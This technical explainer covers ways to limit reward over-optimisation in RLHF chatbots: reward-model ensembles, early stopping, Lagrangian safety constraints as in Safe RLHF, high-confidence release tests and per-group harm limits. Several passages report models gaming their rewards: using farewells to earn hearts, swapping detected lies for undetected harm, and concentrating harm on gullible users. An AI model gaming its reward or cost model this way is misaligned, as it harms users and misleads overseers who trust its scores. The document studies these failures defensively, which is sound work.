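A developer can make the reward harder to exploit instead of restraining the policy. One way is to use an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting points or their data. Their scores tend to be similar for familiar replies and to differ for strange ones. If three models score a piece of gibberish 5, 1 and −2, using the lowest score as the reward gives it −2, whereas using the average gives it about 1.3.

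*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested three ways to combine scores from several reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When the combined score was used to pick the best of many replies, the lowest score and the penalised average showed no over-optimisation, but the plain average did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

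Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead uses one network with three output layers and reports gold scores similar to those of three separate models. Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds and found no significant gain over using the latest one, although ensembles benefited more than other methods from larger reward models.

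An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members disagree. Reward models trained on the same users' ratings will probably all have learned to reward praise. If they score a flattering reply 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, the cautious rules will barely lower its score. Experiments with a gold reward model cannot reveal this problem, because the same gold model is used to label the training data and to measure success.

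Stopping training early is the simplest safeguard and needs no change to the reward. It is hard to know when to stop, however, because the proxy score keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a cautious stopping rule for small simulated environments. The rule requires an upper limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward. It prevented over-optimisation in every case, but lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

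For language models, Lambert describes a more practical check from Bai and colleagues (2022). They split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to evaluate it. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second, which is a reasonable signal to stop training.

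The check detects quirks that one reward model has and the other lacks. It misses any tendency shared by the people whose ratings make up both halves, so two models trained on thumbs ratings could both keep giving flattery high scores. A better check would use a different kind of evidence, such as ratings given after the outcome is known, as in the shopping experiment.

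## Safety constraints on what may be optimised

A KL penalty discourages all changes in a chatbot's behaviour, whether they help or harm users. If developers can measure a particular harm, such as replies that encourage drug use, they can limit it directly and leave the rest of the behaviour free to improve.

### A weight or a limit

Suppose a developer has two candidate policies. Policy A earns an average reward of 1.0 and gives a harmful reply in 1% of conversations. Policy B earns 1.3 and gives a harmful reply in 5%. The developer considers a rate above 2% unacceptable.

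The developer could subtract a multiple of the harm rate from the reward, much as Meta added up weighted scores for hearts, helpfulness and safety. With a weight of 5, A scores 1.0 − 0.05 = 0.95 and B scores 1.3 − 0.25 = 1.05. Training would therefore favour B, although its harm rate is two and a half times the acceptable rate. A scores higher only if the weight is above 7.5, which is B's extra reward divided by its extra harm (0.3/0.04). The developer does not know this threshold in advance, and it changes with the reward. If a new reward model raised B's reward to 1.5, the weight would have to exceed 12.5.

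A constraint states the limit itself. Training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ is the average cost (here the harm rate) and $d$ is the limit. This rules out B however high its reward. A satisfies the limit, but a mixture does better. If the chatbot uses A in 75% of conversations and B in the rest, the harm rate is exactly 2% and the reward is 1.075.

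The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn it into a weighted sum whose weight can move. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

and the weight λ is its multiplier. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while harm is above the limit and falls while it is below.

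With η at 20 and λ starting at 5, policy B wins. Its harm is three percentage points above the limit, so λ rises by 0.6 per round. After five rounds λ is 8 and A wins. A's harm is one percentage point below the limit, so λ falls by 0.2 per round, through 7.8 and 7.6 to 7.4. Then B wins again, which raises λ back to 8. The cycle repeats with three rounds of A for every round of B, which is the 75% mixture.

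The average over this cycle satisfies the limit, but a developer who stops training at the wrong moment will release B. The swings may be smaller in real training, which changes a policy gradually, but the developer still has to check the version it releases.

At the solution, the multiplier of 7.5 is also the rate at which the best reward increases with the limit. Relaxing the limit from 2% to 3% would raise the best reward by 7.5 × 0.01 = 0.075, to 1.15.

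A fixed penalty weight can give the same answer if it applies only to harm above the limit. With a weight of 10 per unit of excess harm, A and B both score 1.0 and the mixture still scores 1.075. Any weight above 7.5 would work, so the developer can choose a large one, although very large weights can make training unstable. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty of this general kind for language models.

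### Separate models for help and harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied constrained training to a chatbot. They asked paid annotators which of two replies was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful in this narrow sense, but a refusal is less harmful. Annotators who had to give one overall preference agreed with each other 61.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness alone and 66.5% for safety alone.

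The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harm comparisons train a cost model $C$ that gives more harmful replies higher scores. A limit on cost needs a meaningful zero, which the Bradley-Terry formula does not supply. Annotators therefore also labelled each reply as harmful or safe, and counted it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful reply, the cost model's loss is

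$$-\ln \sigma(C_w - C_l) - \ln \sigma(s_w C_w) - \ln \sigma(s_l C_l)$$

where $s$ is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push harmful replies above zero and safe ones below it. A harmful reply with a cost of −1 adds 1.31 to the loss through its label term, and one with a cost of +1 adds 0.31.

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, which is a much weaker condition. If nine replies have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of +9, the average is zero even though the tenth reply is harmful. The team set the limit at 0 in the first of three rounds and tightened it to −3 in the other two.

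Their multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ, which keeps it positive:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, \big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

The multiplier λ rises by about 8% when it starts at 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is two points above the limit. The policy trains on $(R - \lambda C)/(1 + \lambda)$, so a large λ changes the balance between reward and cost without making the updates larger.

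The starting model was Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. In each round, the team collected new judgements, trained new reward and cost models, and updated the policy. From the second round, they also wrote prompts to provoke harmful replies from the latest version. Annotators labelled 53.08% of the starting model's replies to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful.

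Some of that improvement probably came from the new safety data, which would have helped other training methods too. A comparison with fixed weights is better evidence of the constraint's effect. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4's judgements still favoured the moving multiplier. They didn't try a weight between 2 and 5, though, and holding the multiplier at its final value might have worked about as well. The experiment is good evidence that a moving multiplier removes the need to search for the right weight, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight could match it.

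Each new round used the previous round's policy as the reference model, so the KL penalty did not limit total drift. The cost limit was less prone to this problem because new labels tied the zero point to the annotators' definition of harm.

### Setting a target for the reward

A developer can use the same mathematics to avoid optimising a reward too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. The two proxy rewards measured how closely the reply's wording matched what a person had actually said next, and whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety as a substitute for true quality.

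When Moskovitz and colleagues optimised either proxy alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the proxy score at the peak a "proxy point". To find the best pair of scores, they fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores and took its highest point. This pair differed from the two separate peaks because the proxies were correlated, and raising one also moved the other. A developer who combines several rewards therefore can't find the useful range of each one in isolation.

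In one version of their method, training then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; -D(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) = \theta_i \;\text{ for each proxy } i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the target for proxy $i$. The policy stays as close to the original model as it can while reaching every target. Because these constraints are equalities, the multipliers can be negative. Training rewards a score that is below its target and penalises one above it. Another version requires only that each score reach its target. Its multiplier can drop to zero once the score is high enough, but the score may still drift past the target when another reward pulls it up.

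Moskovitz and colleagues report that their constrained methods improved quality and that a search procedure can find the targets during a single training run. They also explain that the standard proof of convergence covers the average over training and needs conditions that neural networks do not meet.

Finding the targets requires a better measure of quality than the proxies, at least for occasional checks. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model and located the peak with a gold model. A developer with only user feedback has no gold model, so it would need to collect careful ratings during training. Meta, for example, could have set a target for the heart score at a level where helpfulness had not yet fallen. Training would then not have rewarded the model for using farewells to earn hearts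 beyond the target, though the model could still have used farewells to reach it.

### Testing before release

A constraint in training applies to estimates from a limited number of conversations, so a policy may appear to satisfy it by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a separate test. Their method has four steps:

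1. The developer divides its prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. It trains a candidate policy under a pessimistic constraint, in which the average cost plus a safety margin must stay within the limit.
3. The candidate answers the test prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the developer calculates an upper bound on the true average cost.
4. If the bound is within the limit, the procedure returns the candidate. If not, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

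For $m$ test answers with an average cost of $\bar{C}$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the upper bound is

$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $t$ depends on the confidence required and is about 1.28 for 90%. Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 5. With 400 answers, the bound is +0.02 and the candidate fails. With 1,600 answers and the same average, the bound is −0.14 and it passes.

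The margin during training is more than twice the margin in the test because training compares a huge number of slightly different policies on the same prompts, and some will look safer than they are. The larger margin makes the chosen policy more likely to pass the test. The test uses prompts that were not used in training, so it is a fair check of whether the policy is safe enough.

Under these conditions, the probability that the procedure returns a policy that breaks the limit is at most δ, which is 10% at 90% confidence. This bounds how often the procedure makes that error, not the probability that a particular released policy is unsafe. If every candidate were slightly above the limit, nearly one in ten could pass, and all of those would be unsafe.

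The required sample size is easier to calculate when each conversation is labelled either harmful or harmless. If 1% of conversations are harmful, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% when $n$ reaches 299. About 300 random conversations with no harmful ones are therefore enough to show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If exactly one is harmful, the developer needs 473 in total. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 with no harmful ones.

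Chittepu and colleagues ran their method 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with δ set to 10%. All 30 candidates passed the test, and none broke the limit on a large separate set of prompts. This only just supports the claim that the failure rate is at most 10%, since 30 runs without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence. The runs also resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent.

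The team then compared their method with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. In a single run at each limit, both methods met cost limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only the new one met −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated the new method's replies more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated them less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, a difference that is borderline statistically significant.

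All the guarantees apply to the cost model's scores. Unlike Dai's team, Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the terms that make a score of 0 the boundary between safe and harmful. A limit of 0 therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed level of harm, however confident the developer is that the policy satisfies it.

### Staying near a ranker that works

A search engine that learns from clicks already has a ranker that users tolerate. A new ranker trained with inverse propensity weighting can be much worse when there are few clicks. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) presents a method that keeps the new ranker close to the deployed one until there is enough data to justify a change.

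They compare rankers by exposure, the share of users' attention that each result receives. If $e_0(i)$ is result $i$'s share under the deployed ranker and $e(i)$ is its share under the new one, the difference for a search is

$$D = \sum_i \frac{e(i)^2}{e_0(i)}$$

which is the chi-squared divergence plus 1. Training averages $D$ over searches and maximises a lower bound on the expected number of clicks:

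$$\hat{U}(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}\cdot\frac{1 - \delta}{\delta}\cdot D}$$

where $\hat{U}$ is the estimate from weighted clicks, $Z$ is the number of results a user examines on average, and $N$ is the number of logged searches.

If a page has two results, and everyone looks at the top one while a quarter of users look at the other, then $Z$ is 1.25 and the shares of attention are 0.8 and 0.2. $D$ is 1 if the new ranker keeps the order and 3.25 if it swaps the results. At 95% confidence, the method subtracts $4.9/\sqrt{N}$ for keeping the order and $8.8/\sqrt{N}$ for swapping. If the clicks suggest that a swap would bring 0.05 more clicks per search, the method keeps the order after 1,000 searches, because the extra deduction for swapping is 0.12. After 10,000 searches the extra deduction is 0.04, so the method swaps the results. A KL penalty with a fixed strength would not shrink as evidence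 accumulated.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on three public collections of searches with human relevance judgements, from which they generated artificial clicks. The table gives the quality of the top five results, where 1 is perfect.

| Collection | Deployed ranker | Weighted clicks, 400 searches | With the bound, 400 searches | With the bound, a billion searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
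| Yahoo | 0.677 | 0.659 | 0.677 | 0.730 |
| MSLR-WEB30k | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.434 | 0.480 |
| Istella | 0.635 | 0.576 | 0.635 | 0.706 |

After a billion searches, the method without the bound was at most 0.001 better, so the bound barely reduced final performance. The bound also shortened the initial period in which the new ranker was worse than the old one. On Istella, this period lasted about 400 searches instead of 11,000. The new ranker was still worse at first because the method had to estimate the deployed ranker's behaviour from the logs.

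The simulated users examined results by the same rule that the method assumes, but real users may not. Gupta and colleagues' formula also doesn't support their claim that, with high confidence, the new ranker will never make the user experience worse. The method subtracts a margin even for the deployed ranker, 0.15 clicks per search after 1,000 searches in the example, so a new ranker with a higher bound could still be worse by about that much. In addition, the inequality applies to a ranker chosen in advance, but training picks one using the same clicks. A separate test set, as in the method of Chittepu and colleagues, would deal with this second problem. The team published a follow-up on more robust guarantees in 2024, and the thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) includes both papers.

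In this work, a ranker is "safe" if it is unlikely to lose clicks. A ranker that fills the page with clickbait could satisfy the bound, so the method protects users from the effects of scarce data but not from a badly chosen reward.

### How a guarantee can lapse

A cost model is also a proxy, and training exploits its errors as it does a reward model's. The combined cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation classified 85.8% of replies correctly. If it were equally accurate on safe and harmful replies, and 2% of replies were harmful, it would flag about 16% of all replies. Nine in ten of those flags would be false alarms, and it would still miss one harmful reply in seven. A policy can lower its measured cost by replacing harm the model detects with harm it misses, as the booking chatbot did when Williams and colleagues filtered out its lies.

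A cost model built from users' complaints would miss harmful responses that users enjoy, such as encouragement to gamble, so its training labels need to come from trained reviewers or from users who have since seen the consequences.

A guarantee also applies only to the policy that was tested. At Composer's rate of more than 140 releases a month, checking 300 conversations per release would require about 42,000 labels a month. If every candidate were just over its limit and δ were 10%, up to 14 unsafe versions a month could pass. Using the same test prompts each time would save labels, but the developer would gradually select versions that happen to do well on those prompts.

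A change in users' requests can push the harm rate over the limit even if the policy stays the same. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 20% of dangerous requests and to no others. If dangerous requests make up 5% of its traffic, the harm rate is 1%. If more users learn that it sometimes complies and the share of dangerous requests rises to 15%, the harm rate becomes 3%. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the distribution of prompts doesn't change, and that people may reword requests to avoid detection.

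A developer has to keep measuring harm after release and be ready to tighten the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that balances reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing its weights. Corrections should therefore be quicker than retraining, though the method still depends on the cost model.

### Harm concentrated in a few users

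Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users get harmful replies in half of their conversations, and no one else gets any. If everyone uses the chatbot equally often, 1% of all conversations are harmful, which is within a limit of 2%. Even if those users got harmful replies in every conversation, the overall rate would be 2% and still satisfy the limit.

When a safety constraint limits only average harm, training concentrates the permitted harm where it increases reward the most, such as among the gullible 2% of users in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. Training does the same with divergence when only its average is limited.

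Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove the general point with a simple construction. If the average damage may be at most 0.1 and damage above 1 is unacceptable, 9% of cases can each suffer damage of 1.1 while everyone else suffers none. The average is 0.099. They propose a chance constraint instead, which limits the share of bad cases:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

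Here $\Delta_i$ is the fall in the log-probability of a known safe reply to prompt $i$, compared with the reference model. The constraint allows this fall to exceed τ on at most a share α of the prompts.

A count of violations jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, which gives training no slope to follow. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with $\max(0,\, 1 + \beta(\Delta_i - \tau))$, which is never smaller than the count. With their settings of $\tau = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10$, a fall $\Delta_i$ of 0.05 counts as half a violation, 0.1 as one and 0.3 as three. They then follow the ordinary training direction, making the smallest correction needed whenever it would break the constraint.

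They tested the method by fine-tuning three open models on ordinary tasks after replacing half of the 1,000 training examples with harmful ones. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier defences. The setting resembles feedback from users who reward harm, but the constraint covered prompts from a public dataset on AI safety, not prompts from people.

Applying this method to people would require choosing α, the share of cases allowed to exceed the threshold, carefully. Entesari and Fazlyab set it at 5%, which would permit a system that seriously harmed 2% of users. The exact count also does not measure how far a case exceeds the threshold, although the replacement used in training does.

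Other work uses tighter constraints. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) places a limit on each training example instead of on their average. This prevents the average from hiding harm to a group, as long as the examples include that group, but a mislabelled example could block a useful change. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares whole distributions of cost, and the new policy must not exceed any level of cost more often than the reference model does. The paper reports less harm than with limits on the average, and similar helpfulness.

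A policy can meet even that condition while shifting harm from some users to others. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful reply in 1% of every user's conversations. A new policy that gives equally harmful replies in half of the conversations of 2% of users, and none to anyone else, has the same overall distribution of cost, so it passes. To detect the difference, the developer has to record which user received each reply.

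It could set a limit for every group of users $g$, with a separate multiplier for each:

$$L = J_R(\pi) - \sum_g \lambda_g\,\big(J_{C,g}(\pi) - d\big)$$

In the example, the affected group's 50% harm rate would raise that group's own multiplier, and good results for everyone else could not offset it.

Checking a small group this way requires a large random sample. To find 300 conversations from a group that makes up 2% of users, the developer would have to draw about 15,000 conversations. If it checked 50 groups and wanted 95% confidence in all the results together, it would need about 690 harmless conversations from each group. The developer also has to know which groups matter. In the same simulation, one chatbot chose whom to encourage by their favourite colour, which a developer who grouped users by age and country might never notice.

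The developer could avoid choosing groups by calculating each user's harm rate and limiting the average for the worst-off 2%. In the example that average is 50%, which exceeds any sensible limit. But some users will have high harm rates by chance. If everyone had ten conversations and the same 1% risk in each, the worst-off 2% would still average about 12%. The developer should therefore identify the worst-off users from some of their conversations and measure their harm rate in the rest.

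### The missing test on live feedback

These methods have had little testing on live user feedback, the kind that makes them necessary. Dai's and Chittepu's teams used paid annotators' judgements, Gupta's team simulated clicks, and Entesari and Fazlyab used fixed datasets. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer in its aims. It proposes maximising a mixture of engagement, emotional fit and safety under a cost limit with a moving multiplier, but it is only a proposal and doesn't show how users would respond. There seems to be no published trial in which a developer trained on live user feedback under such a constraint and measured the harm separately.

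Meta's experiment with hearts could be adapted to test a fixed limit on safety violations. The company would cap violations at 11.4%, the rate of the version trained without hearts, train the model to earn as many hearts as possible within that limit, and compare it with the fixed-we version in an A/B test. This would show how many fewer hearts the model earns under the limit. Reviewers could then check conversations with very trusting or distressed users separately, to see whether the remaining violations fall mostly on them.
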